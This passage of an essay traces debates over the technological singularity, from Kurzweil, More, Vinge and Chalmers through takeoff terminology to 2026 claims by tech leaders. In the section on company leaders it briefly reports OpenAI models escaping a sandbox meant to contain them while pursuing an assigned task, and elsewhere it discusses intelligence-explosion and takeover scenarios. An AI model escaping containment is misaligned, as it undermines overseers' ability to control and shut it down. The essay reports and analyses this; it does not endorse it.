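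Modis did make his view testable. If milestones kept arriving exponentially, new ones were due in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but if they followed an S-curve, the next was due around 2033. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update two decades after his first forecast, he reported that none of the three had appeared. But he decided what counted as a milestone, and someone else might have counted the smartphone or deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies modern AI.

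### Whether the brain gets harder to understand

Kurzweil always thought that AI would depend on software as well as hardware. His plan for the software was to work out how the brain operates, region by region, and copy its methods. He told More that researchers had already modelled at least two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions and would finish the rest by 2029. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, neuroscientists and AI researchers objected that nobody had more than the faintest idea how to do this.

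Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft who had also founded an institute for brain research, expected progress to be slow. In a 2011 essay for *Technology Review*, he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves attributed this to a "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system such as the brain, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each advance takes more work than the one before. They added that Kurzweil's law summarised past trends and, unlike a law of physics, could stop holding.

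In the equations, the complexity brake is the claim that returns to knowledge fall, so the power is below 1. Growth would then continue without a wall or a surge. Allen and Greaves supported the claim with neuroscientists' experience, not with measurements, but Kurzweil had not measured the power for brain research either.

Kurzweil replied that the brain's design is much simpler than the brain itself. He had argued this since at least 2002, when he estimated that the useful information in the human genome compresses to 23 million bytes, about half of it for the brain. In his 2006 reply to Kelly, he put the total at 30 to 100 million bytes. That is far too little to list a hundred trillion connections individually, so the brain must develop by applying compact rules repeatedly and by learning. This argument limits how much information evolution had to supply, but it could still take people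 a long time to understand the result, just as players have studied Go for thousands of years even though its rules fit on a page.

He also liked to compare brain research with the Human Genome Project. Biochemists were sceptical in 1990 because they had just spent a year transcribing a ten-thousandth of the genome. If the amount doubles every year, it takes only about 13 years to transcribe the rest, and the project did finish on time. But a genome has a known number of letters, and each is about as hard to read as the last. Nobody knows how many discoveries understanding the brain will take, so a doubling in the resolution of brain scanners cannot be used to predict when researchers will understand it.

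### Slow organisations

In 2002, Max More accepted much of Kurzweil's analysis and called it the most persuasive anyone had developed, but he questioned how quickly people would use what engineers invented. Steel mills, electricity and the telephone had taken decades to have widespread effects. As a business adviser, he had repeatedly seen companies buy powerful customer-management software and fail with it because they did not change their procedures or their employees' incentives.

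Max More expected such delays to change the shape of the curve as well as postpone it. Kurzweil's model might overstate progress in the early years, while habits held technology back, and understate it near the end, once people could use new technology to change those habits. More could not put these delays into equations, so he gave only a range for the singularity, by which he meant a surge. It would come no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, and his best guess was around the middle of the century. He distrusted any argument that progress was inevitable, and worried that people would wait for the singularity as they would for a religious "rapture".

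Kurzweil thought they were only about five years apart. He replied that adoption was speeding up too, and showed More a chart of how long successive inventions had taken to reach a quarter of the American population. But the chart measures how soon people acquire a technology, and the companies in More's example had already bought theirs. Kurzweil expected organisations that could not adapt to lose out to those that could. He wrote that cultural resistance was like stones in a stream, and that the water would flow around them.

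They disagreed most clearly over More's claim that slow-moving parts of society hold back the fast ones. Kurzweil answered that farmers who still ploughed with oxen had not slowed down Intel. But Intel does not depend on those farmers to design chips, whereas a machine with human abilities needs software as well as hardware. Kurzweil himself estimated that the productivity of software developers doubled every six years, while hardware doubled every year. At those rates, software productivity would improve 32-fold over 30 years and hardware a billionfold. If progress towards the machine depends on both, a forecaster who extends only the hardware curve will expect the machine too soon.

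## The charge that the singularity is a religion, 1998 to 2026

The comparison with the rapture that worried Max More in 2002 was already a joke in science fiction. In some Protestant teaching, Christ will suddenly take believers up from the earth in immortal bodies and leave everyone else behind. The Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod applied this idea to the singularity in *The Cassini Division* (1998). Shalizi (1999) quoted MacLeod's phrase as "the Rapture for nerds" in a review titled *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*.

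The novel is the earliest printed use that later discussions mention, but MacLeod may not have invented the phrase. In the online conversation *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), one reader recalled that the character Ellen Ngwethu uses it to mock the Outwarders, a posthuman faction. The novelist Charles Stross replied that MacLeod said he had picked it up elsewhere, though Stross could not remember where. MacLeod had also written about the singularity without mocking it. In his 1996 novel *The Stone Canal*, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, a speaker promises that people will one day control the singularity as they learned to control fire.

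The wording with "of" became a book title, *The Rapture of the Nerds*. Cory Doctorow says in *Argosy Magazine (with Charlie Stross)* (Doctorow and Stross, 2004) that he and Stross "nicked" it from MacLeod for their own comic stories. Stross called himself "a skeptic, not a hater", Doctorow found parts of the singularity story exciting, and neither man meant the title as a refutation. In an interview quoted by Canavan (2008), Stross complained mainly about other novelists, who had turned Vinge's idea into "magic pixie dust that could do anything".

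People who joke that the singularity is a religion may mean any of three things: that it has the same form as Christian belief about the end of the world, that people believe in it for religious reasons, or that it is therefore false. Scholars can test the first claim by comparing texts, but the second requires evidence about believers. Even if both are true, the forecast could still be right.

### The form of Christian end-time belief

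Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a detailed case for the resemblance. In ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, good people suffer in a corrupt world, God is about to defeat evil, and the saved will live for ever in a new kingdom with purified bodies. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, found a parallel for each element in popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil. In these books, people suffer because their bodies learn slowly, forget and die. Evolution takes the place of God's plan and will soon rescue them. They will upload their minds and live for ever in cyberspace, and sufficiently powerful computers will resurrect the dead by simulating them. Nearly all of these writers reject the Christian God.

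Some of the religious language is explicit. Geraci notes that Kurzweil called his work a "spiritual quest" and wrote of the need for a new religion. *The Singularity Is Near* includes a joke picture of Kurzweil as a street prophet of the end times.

The resemblance depends heavily on which author's singularity is meant. Good's five steps contain no immortality or resurrection, and a person could accept all five while expecting to die at 80. Geraci points out that Kevin Warwick, another writer he includes in the group, expected people to add computers to their brains instead of leaving their bodies. The general pattern, in which a bad present soon gives way to a far better future, is also not specifically Christian. In *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity by* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 1998), David Brin found it among Marxists, Freudians, eugenicists, 1950s promoters of nuclear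 power, and space colony enthusiasts of the 1970s and 1980s.

The comparison with the rapture is harder to sustain, because the rapture is sudden, transforms the body and separates believers from everyone else. Kurzweil expected bodies to be transformed, but over decades. Vinge thought the change might be sudden, but did not say it would favour those who believed in it. Hughes found the separation most clearly in Moravec, who wrote that a being that falls behind its neighbours is "likely to be eaten", and that this might routinely happen to humans who stayed too long on Earth.

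Hughes thought that most Singularitarians had a "Left Behind" expectation that they and other well-connected technical people would be among those who merged with superintelligence. The name comes from a series of Christian novels about the people who remain after the rapture. He illustrated this with Moravec's books, which are poor evidence of what most Singularitarians thought. Hughes also quoted a list of differences between the singularity and the rapture that somebody, presumably a Singularitarian, had added to Wikipedia. The list included "no insider privilege" and "no revenge against non-believers". Moravec's future fits "no insider privilege" badly, but Yudkowsky had explicitly said that anyone who hoped to leave the rest of humanity behind did not count as a Singularitarian.

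Geraci argued that Western expectations of transcendent machines not only resemble apocalyptic belief but result from its pervasive influence. He contrasted the West with Japan, where Shinto and Buddhism allow objects to share in the sacred. Shinto priests performed rituals when some factories installed their first industrial robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. Geraci argued that this background helped the Japanese welcome robots into ordinary life without expecting them to end history. The comparison fits his explanation, but Japan and the West differ in much besides religion, and he compared publications and public actions rather than surveying people's beliefs.

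Hughes described a longer and less specifically Christian inheritance. He began with the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, in which a king searches for immortality, and a Buddhist text that promises lives of 80,000 years. By his account, Enlightenment thinkers adopted these hopes and proposed to achieve them through science. Condorcet, Benjamin Franklin and William Godwin all thought that people might eventually use reason to conquer death.

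### Why people believe it

More's own history is some of the best evidence for a religious motive, because technology took over a role for him that religion might have filled. In his exchange with Kurzweil, he recalled with some embarrassment that he was interested in "psychic stuff" in his early teens. He gave up both this and traditional religion as he learned more science. With "those paths to any form of transcendence closed", he concluded that people could surpass human limits only through science and technology.

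More still warned that the singularity was especially likely to attract people who wanted to be saved, whom he called "Passive Singularitarians". He already knew of advocates of life extension who apparently neither exercised nor ate well because they expected medicine to cure ageing before they died. He thought the danger was greater when people imagined the singularity as a single moment, and greater still when they saw it as the inevitable result of other people's work. The only benefit he saw was that passive belief in the singularity might replace something more unreasonable.

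Vinge's suggestion that all previous rules might be thrown away "in the blink of an eye" particularly bothered Max More, who thought it came dangerously close to encouraging belief in a "Future Rapture". Hughes quotes a New Testament passage that says the dead will rise "in the twinkling of an eye". But Vinge's phrase is also ordinary English, so the similarity may be accidental.

Outside critics proposed motives other than a desire for salvation. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, described the beliefs of many of his friends and colleagues as a dogma he called "cybernetic totalism" in *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier, 2000). He listed six parts, beginning with the idea that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality and ending with a "criticality", perhaps around 2020, after which being human would be impossible or very different. He called this last part an eschatology,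 a doctrine about the end of the world. But he attributed its appeal to the pleasure of a simple theory and to academics' wish to place their own discipline above all others.

Lanier's main technical objection was that believers confused ideal computers with real ones, which are hard to improve and break for reasons people cannot always analyse. He also thought the belief was already doing harm, because people who expected computers to become intelligent were more willing to adapt themselves to bad software. His example was Americans who took out unneeded loans to improve credit ratings calculated by crude programs.

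In 2008 the science journalist John Horgan debated Kurzweil at the Singularity Summit and dismissed the singularity as an escapist and pseudoscientific fantasy. Horgan (2025), in *The Singularity Cult*, repeated that verdict and wrote that the singularity's followers were too clever to worship God and so worshipped technology. But he now thought the belief mattered more, and he no longer found its followers funny. ChatGPT had surprised him, and some of the world's richest men now held versions of the belief and had allied themselves with President Trump.

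Horgan relied partly on the astrophysicist Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*, which examines whether superintelligence, immortality and the settlement of space are feasible or desirable. He credited Becker with helping him see the singularity as an outgrowth of capitalism, whose leaders want more money and power, and longer lives to enjoy them. Becker had shown a clip of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying that climate change would not be particularly difficult to address once a really powerful superintelligence existed. If such a promise persuades governments to leave climate change to a future machine, More's worry about passivity applies on a larger scale.

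Some of Horgan's evidence against the forecast is weak. He wrote that there had been no breakthroughs against cancer since 2008. But in 2011 American regulators approved the first of a new class of drugs that release the immune system to attack tumours, and the research behind the class won a Nobel Prize in 2018. Those drugs came from ordinary biology, so they give Kurzweil's forecast little support either.

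Fear of death, intellectual pride and love of money are different motives, but one person can have all three. The critics inferred them from books, public talks and believers they knew. Like More's account, this evidence shows that some transhumanists have religious motives, but not how common those motives are.

### What resemblance and motive can show

The critic Sam Kahn drew a conclusion about a forecast's content from its religious tone. Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, quoted Elon Musk's prediction that "Money won't matter in 2036". He at first took it seriously as economics, but then decided it was a preacher's vision of a perfect world, from a man with products to sell, and not an economic prediction. It could easily be both, because people will be able to check in 2036 whether they still need money, whatever Musk's reasons were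 for saying they wouldn't.

To reject a claim because of where it came from is to commit the genetic fallacy. For example, in *New Atlantis* (1626), Francis Bacon imagined scientists who would prolong life, conquer disease and transplant "one species into another". Hughes places these hopes in a tradition that grew out of religion, yet people now live much longer on average than in Bacon's day, and biologists routinely move genes between species. Geraci avoided this fallacy, because he wanted the public to debate the religious content of the books whether or not their predictions were accurate.

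Motive can still affect how much weight a belief deserves. If someone would have expected the singularity whatever the evidence, their expectation is almost no evidence that it will happen. It is then sensible to ignore their confidence and examine their argument. Their confidence is not evidence against the singularity either, since wishing for something does not usually make it less likely.

Brin's list suggests a better argument from resemblance. If most earlier promises that technology would soon transform human life failed, anyone who knows only that the singularity is another such promise should start by doubting it. Even Broderick, one of the idea's main advocates, called the forecast a "profoundly suspect suggestion" in 1998, because people had heard similar things in prophecies of the end times, and he regretted that its dates fell so close to theirs. The argument's strength depends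 on which promises are listed. Brin's examples are mostly disappointments, and a list that included vaccination and powered flight would look more encouraging. Direct evidence about machines can also outweigh a poor record.

Kurzweil offered More a bolder defence. He suggested that people might have an innate desire for salvation "precisely to anticipate the Singularity", in which case religions had hijacked the singularity. This argument is very weak, because evolution shaped human desires through what helped past generations to survive and have children, and an event in the twenty-first century could not have influenced that. A Christian could use the same reasoning to argue that the desire for salvation anticipates the rapture. Kurzweil introduced the idea with "perhaps", and he agreed with More that passive waiting was dangerous because technology could go badly wrong.

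A stronger reply is that religions promise salvation, whereas many people who expect the singularity think it could kill everyone. But Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, told the historian Nils Gilman that there was something to "the rapture of the nerds", because people expected AI either to bring heaven on earth or to kill everybody, with "nothing in between". In *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, Gilman (2026) extended this argument with an idea from the political philosopher Eric Voegelin, who had accused Marxists and fascists of trying to bring the last judgement into ordinary history. Gilman argued that it made no difference whether the expected end was abundance or extinction, because in either case a small group of initiates believed they were overseeing a process that would soon deliver the final verdict.

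Gilman is right that the possibility of disaster does not separate the singularity from religion, since Christian accounts of the end of the world include damnation. But some of the people he discusses allow for outcomes between salvation and disaster. He reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the decade above 10 per cent. Someone who gives that estimate could still think the most likely future is neither heaven nor extinction. Gilman's complaint that the number seemed to come from nowhere is more serious, because others can't easily check or correct a probability without knowing the reasoning behind it.

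A better distinction is between a guaranteed outcome and one that depends on conditions. Max More thought a Surge was highly likely but not inevitable. He thought it would take enormous work and some luck, and that a biological war or a cultural revolt against change could prevent it. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge began his forecast with "If this goes on" and asked his audience to assume a few more decades of exponential improvement in computing. Anyone can check whether that improvement continues, and if it doesn't, his forecast gives no reason to expect the singularity.

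### Four signs of dogma

A belief is a dogma, in the sense relevant here, if its holder allows no evidence to count against it. Such a belief may be true, and a person without any religion can hold one. Readers cannot see into a writer's mind, but they can look for four habits that protect a forecast from evidence:

- **Inevitability.** The writer says that the event will happen whatever people do. This is reasonable for an eclipse, because astronomers can show the calculation and have been right many times. It is suspicious when every obstacle simply becomes something that progress will overcome.
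- **A date that moves without explanation.** Forecasters often have to revise dates, and a good one says which assumption failed. Changing the event can serve the same purpose as changing the date. The Millerites, an American religious movement, expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, and some of them later taught that the date had been right but that the event had taken place in heaven.
- **No observation that would count against the claim.** Kelly told Gilman that people can recognise a singularity only in retrospect, as with the invention of language. If so, a forecaster can always say that it has begun and nobody has noticed.
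- **Discouragement of detailed inquiry.** A writer who says that nobody can know anything about the event prevents others from working out what it implies and checking it. Sandberg had objected to this habit in 1998.

One passage from each side shows how the signs work. The passage that troubled More comes from the shortened version of Vinge's 1993 paper. Vinge wrote that the change would throw away "all the human rules", perhaps in the blink of an eye, in a runaway "beyond any hope of control". He added that developments once expected in a million years, if ever, would likely happen in the next century. He makes the loss of control sound inevitable, though he qualifies the speed with "perhaps" and the timing with "likely". He does not move a predicted date. The last sign is the clearest, because Vinge went on to say that people must discard their old models, which leaves a reader with little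 to investigate. But elsewhere in the full paper, he listed observations that would suggest he was wrong.

The full paper is again more cautious. Vinge began its sentence about the rules with "From the human point of view" and wrote "I think it's fair" to call the event a singularity. Kahn quotes the more absolute wording as evidence that Vinge's thinking was religious, so some of what he objects to may come from cuts made for a magazine.

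Kurzweil's passage comes from his reply to More, who had suggested that a cultural revolt might stop the singularity. Kurzweil answered that progress was so deeply rooted in civilisation that "halting this process is essentially impossible", and that two world wars and the Cold War had not made "the slightest dent" in the underlying trends. The sign of inevitability is plain, but it is less clear whether anything could count against the claim. Kurzweil had collected decades of data, and a lasting fall below his curves would contradict him, but he did not say how large or how long the fall would have to be. Readers need that threshold because he treated even a world war as a minor disturbance. The other two signs are absent, since he gave a date, 2029, for understanding the brain, and equations that More could examine.

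Critics can be dogmatic too, and Lanier's discussion of the Turing test comes close. In 2000 he wrote that a program would certainly win the annual contest based on the test within a few years, but that this need not mean the machine had become intelligent, because the human judge might have become less so. He was right that a judge's low standards can make a program look clever. But he gave no way to tell the two explanations apart, so no conversation with a machine could count against his view. A fairer test would use tasks whose results do not depend on a judge's impressions, such as proving a new theorem. Lanier was unusually frank about the limits of his case, writing that his disputes with the cybernetic totalists depended partly on "taste and faith", and that his refusal to treat computers as deserving of empathy ultimately rested on his "particular faith".

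## Researchers replace the word and company leaders revive it, 2006 to 2026

So many people dismissed the singularity as a religion that Yudkowsky (2007) listed their view as a separate meaning of the word. He called it "Apocalyptism" and described it as the belief that some crazy nerds expect an unspecified huge nerd thing to happen. He complained that people picked it up from blog posts about newspaper articles. He wanted claims about the singularity to have premises and conclusions, and he sorted the existing claims into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a stronger one.

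| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. | Kurzweil |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future weirder than most science fiction. | Nobody can predict what a superhuman mind will do without being at least as intelligent. | Vinge |
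| Intelligence explosion | Minds smarter than people can use their intelligence to become smarter still. | Each improvement leads on average to more than one other of similar size, until progress nears physical limits. | Good, Yudkowsky |

The three schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the computers of 2099 contradicts the other two schools. The event horizon school holds that nobody can know what such minds will build, and the intelligence explosion school holds that they will work at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, so Moore's law will greatly underestimate their progress. These two schools also conflict with each other, because "intelligence will surge towards physical limits" is a prediction about life beyond the horizon.

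The claims conflict much less if they apply to different periods. A forecaster can trust the curve until machines take over the design work, expect an explosion then, and admit ignorance about what follows. Vinge held roughly this position in 1993. Kurzweil could not adopt it without giving up his date of 2045, 16 years after he expected machines to reach human level.

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg (2010) listed nine meanings of the term, including infinite progress, which he thought few people, if any, considered plausible. He found the same three main groups as Yudkowsky, and noted that Bostrom had already identified them in 1998. He then compared mathematical models, because writing down a model forces people to state their assumptions.

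In the simplest model, machine intelligence rises in a straight line from a very low level. People hardly notice differences between machines far below human level. The range of human intelligence is narrow, so when machines cross it, observers think they see a sudden jump. A forecaster could be badly surprised even though the trend never changed.

In another model, two effects that are each too weak to cause an explosion could cause one together. Suppose doubling existing knowledge makes discovery 62 per cent faster, and doubling research equipment makes it 32 per cent faster. If people keep investing part of their output in equipment, knowledge and equipment grow together, and each time both double, discovery becomes about 2.14 times as fast. Growth is hyperbolic whenever that figure is above 2, even with a constant population.

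Sandberg noticed that economists often chose equations that kept growth from becoming infinite on a finite date. Some he quotes called a model of knowledge plausible only if this held and knowledge also never started from nothing on a finite date. Only exponential growth meets both conditions. Sandberg objected that a model does not have to hold for all time. A curve that reaches infinity in 2060 might describe 2030 accurately if something outside the model stops the growth in between.

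### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into an argument whose steps people could reject separately. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long, which he took to mean within centuries.
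2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, meaning within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise applies only if nothing stops the process. Chalmers said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. The first was that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it by simulating its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should manage it much faster. Carl Shulman and Bostrom found a problem with the evolutionary argument. Intelligent life may be extraordinarily unlikely to evolve, but only planets where it did have observers, so our own existence doesn't show that evolving it was easy.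 In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers accepted that such worries were serious enough to make the evolutionary argument secondary.

Chalmers's second premise required the method that produces AI to be "extendible", meaning that it could easily be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Sex produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has the same limitation, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Emulation therefore gives little direct support to the second premise, although it is the method that best supports the first. Chalmers answered that fast emulated brains could help to find an extendible method, and that machine learning was probably extendible already.

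The third premise depends on what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. To support it, he argued that a fairly small difference in ability between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. This is weak support because Turing's inventions were not more intelligent than Turing, though the example does show that small differences between designers can matter enormously to what they invent.

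Chalmers showed that the argument works for any ability if having more of it makes a system proportionately better at building systems with that ability, so intelligence need not be a single thing. Programming is a plausible candidate. An explosion in programming ability would bring an explosion in science only if the two are correlated, and he considered the strength of such correlations an open question. He thought the most likely obstacle was motivation, since people might decide not to build such machines, or the machines might decide not to build successors.

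Chalmers's paper drew twenty-six articles in response. He counted about four that fully endorsed a singularity, about eleven that were sympathetic, three that were mildly sceptical and seven that were wholly sceptical. Only three of the seven engaged with his arguments in detail. The AI researcher Drew McDermott, for example, objected that ever-smaller gains would approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions required every step to be at least as large as the first. This answers the formal objection but leaves open whether steps of that size would continue. Hanson thought the conclusion was too weak to matter, since rising IQ scores and cultural progress would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers pointed out that a gain of three IQ points a decade adds only 90 points in 300 years.

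He was mildly disappointed that nobody had focused on the proportionality thesis, because he suspected that the whole argument depended on it. The best test of it came from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. In the teacher's version, a superteacher is someone whom people have taught to teach better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better ones. There would then "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Nobody expects one, presumably because there is a limit to what teaching can do for a human brain. Machine design may not have a comparable limit nearby, but Good's reasoning alone cannot establish that.

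### The retreat from the word

Researchers could do all of this without the word "singularity". Sandberg reported that some critics wanted to avoid the word altogether. He thought it had led people to assume that the idea involved an infinity and dismiss it as unphysical. The blog post *The singularity overview and framework* (2012) divided the subject into explosion, unfriendliness and inevitability theses. A reader could accept that machines would improve themselves rapidly while denying that they would be hostile or unstoppable.

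Meanwhile, organisations were using the word as a brand. The Singularity Institute held its first Singularity Summit, a public conference, at Stanford in 2006. In 2008 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University, which became known for teaching executives about fast-improving technologies. Transpolitica distinguishes a business use of the word, for companies disrupted by such technologies, from Kurzweil's use, which covers every part of human life at once. In December 2012 Singularity University took over the summit, and the institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two organisations. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013. The deal was the immediate reason for the change, although Yudkowsky had been complaining since 2007 about people who mashed the three schools into "Singularity paste".

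In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky returned to Good's phrase and distinguished it from the general acceleration of technology. He asked what a mind gains by using its abilities to improve itself, which is close to asking whether the proportionality thesis is true.

Bostrom rejected the word outright in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that people had used it in many confused senses and that it had acquired techno-utopian, almost millenarian associations, most of them irrelevant to his argument. He wrote instead of a "takeoff" from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, and set out what its speed depends on:

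rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the system does most of the work of improving itself and recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as the system improves, growth can be hyperbolic.

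The new terms are also inconsistent. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took days or less. The wiki entry *AI Takeoff* classifies both years and decades as "soft", so a three-year takeoff is moderate on Bostrom's scale but soft on the wiki's. In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on economic growth, in which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expected a slow takeoff in this sense and still considered an intelligence explosion very likely, a combination that is hard to express with the word "singularity".

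In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, defined "transformative AI" as AI that causes a change comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such AI would not need to be superintelligent or to improve itself. Others kept the idea of an intelligence explosion but specified what would drive it. *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves its software, its chip designs and the production of chips. The software loop will probably come first, because training a model takes less time than building a factory. If the software loop alone can drive an explosion, AI progress should speed up even when the supply of chips is fixed, and researchers can look for this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the result could be roughly a century of technological progress in a few years.

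### The word returns

Kurzweil kept using the word. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he also kept both of his dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. But he now defined the singularity as a millions-fold expansion of human intelligence, whereas in 2005 he had written of a billion-fold expansion. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing. If they do, the expansion he predicts for 2045 is now smaller by a factor of several hundred, and on his own curves it would come years earlier.

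In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He also wrote that the singularity happens "bit by bit" and that progress follows "one smooth curve", which looks vertical ahead and flat behind. The event horizon metaphor suits this gradual change, since an astronaut could cross the horizon of a large black hole without noticing. But nobody outside a horizon can see past it, and Altman predicted with some confidence that intelligence and energy would become wildly abundant in the 2030s and that people would still love their families and swim in lakes.

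Altman predicted that systems able to work out novel insights would probably arrive in 2026, and that robots able to do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027. He was right about 2026. That October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers generated by one of its models, addressing more than 370 open problems (Jeremy Kahn, *Welcome to the singularity*, Fortune, 2026). Altman has also said that AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*).

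Someone extending the trends of 2025 could have made the same predictions without expecting a singularity. The essay belongs to Good's tradition only where Altman calls using AI tools to build better AI a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". That claim would be wrong if the tools kept improving but AI research got no faster. Altman did not say how much faster research should get or by when, though he wrote that scientists already reported being two or three times more productive. Readers cannot easily check this against scientists' pay. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, argued that pay might rise by only about 10 per cent even if output rose much more, and that both would lag behind the technology by years.

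In 2026 other company leaders began to announce that the singularity had arrived. Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity", but his statement included no definition or measurement that could prove it wrong. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, was more cautious and said humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity", which implies that the singularity is still ahead but gives no date for it.

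Altman agreed with Musk in a July podcast, adding that it would be "awesome for the world". OpenAI models had recently escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. An expert named Jackson told Fortune (2026) that such an escape would be one part of the singularity, but that the other part, an AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself, "didn't happen at all". The models had been trying to finish a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson's conditions are demanding but explicit. The same article contrasts Altman's gradual version with an unmistakable and unpredictable break, which it attributes to Kurzweil. That description fits Vinge much better, since Kurzweil had denied for two decades that there would be a discontinuity.

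Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, gave the most exact date. In August they told investors that the world had entered the singularity "as of January 1st", though they conceded that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Their evidence came from Stripe's own business. From January, new sign-ups rose 50 per cent year over year, the largest jump in the company's history. The number of companies incorporating through one of its products more than doubled, and the median new customer earned 50 per cent more than the median new customer a year earlier.

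If those rates fell back to their earlier trend, the Collisons would have to explain why. While they last, they are a discontinuity in Stripe's figures, and AI is a plausible cause. Jeremy Kahn also cites an analysis of census data in which the number of one-person firms has risen by 20 per cent since 2025 while the formation of larger ones has stayed roughly flat. This fits the idea that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, let one founder do the work of several employees. It is little evidence on whether machines are more intelligent than people or are designing their own successors.

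### Clark's lecture to the IMF

In May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was asking himself how to get his mind "right with living through the singularity" (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 458*). On 17 October he gave a lecture at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok. Introducing the text of the lecture, he wrote that people might quibble over details but that "we're in the early stages of the singularity" (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*). He believed this because AI had begun to work at the frontier of human science, sometimes autonomously.

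Jeremy Kahn reported that Clark defined the singularity as the point when AI speeds up science so much that people struggle to keep pace, a definition Clark credited to Vinge. Mathematics met that standard in October, when some mathematicians expected to need months or even years to understand OpenAI's proofs. The claim would not hold for science in general if fields that depend on slow experiments did not follow, or if people caught up with the backlog. Clark's definition is looser than Vinge's own, which required superhuman intelligence, and closer to Stiegler's 1989 picture of people overwhelmed by trying to keep up.

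Clark also presented economic scenarios for 2030, which the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan reports in *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026). Without a further boost from AI, American GDP would reach about $33.5 trillion in 2025 prices. A modest boost would raise that by 1.6 per cent and a substantial one by 8.3 per cent. In the extreme scenario, AI takes over complex research and speeds up its own improvement, and GDP reaches $44.4 trillion, 32.4 per cent above the baseline.

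By then, the American economy in the extreme scenario would be growing at 15.4 per cent a year, fast enough to double in just under five years. That is a little slower than the four-year doubling of world output in Christiano's slow takeoff. A GDP of around $34 trillion in 2030 would rule out the extreme scenario but would not refute Clark's statement that the singularity has begun, because his modest scenario predicts almost exactly that figure.

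Fortune published a package of articles on the revival in November. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) collects six short views on whether people can align AI with human values, whether they should merge with it and whether it will become conscious. None of the six people quoted says whether a singularity is under way. Kurzweil comes closest, saying that putting language into machines let people expand who they are and that this would continue exponentially. He calls this "the definition of humans", and no observation could count against a definition. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, makes a prediction that a survey could test. He expects a significant proportion of researchers, perhaps most, to regard AI systems as serious candidates for consciousness relatively soon.

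### More's non-singular singularity

Max More, who had argued for a Surge since 1998, returned to the subject in 2025, as company leaders were starting to use the word "Singularity". He published *Putting Brakes on the Singularity* in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, in June, less than two weeks after Altman's essay, and *The Non-Singular Singularity* in August. He had described most of the brakes before, such as slow organisations and people's reluctance to change their habits. He also pointed to conflicting national regulations, and he still doubted that human-level AI would lead immediately to superintelligence.

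More's categories in the August essay resemble Yudkowsky's three schools. He asked, in a sentence that one reader quoted back to him, whether people could keep accelerating change but avoid an intelligence explosion and a prediction horizon. He was treating the three as separate outcomes that people might be able to choose between, whereas the Extropians' lexicon had combined acceleration and unpredictability in one definition.

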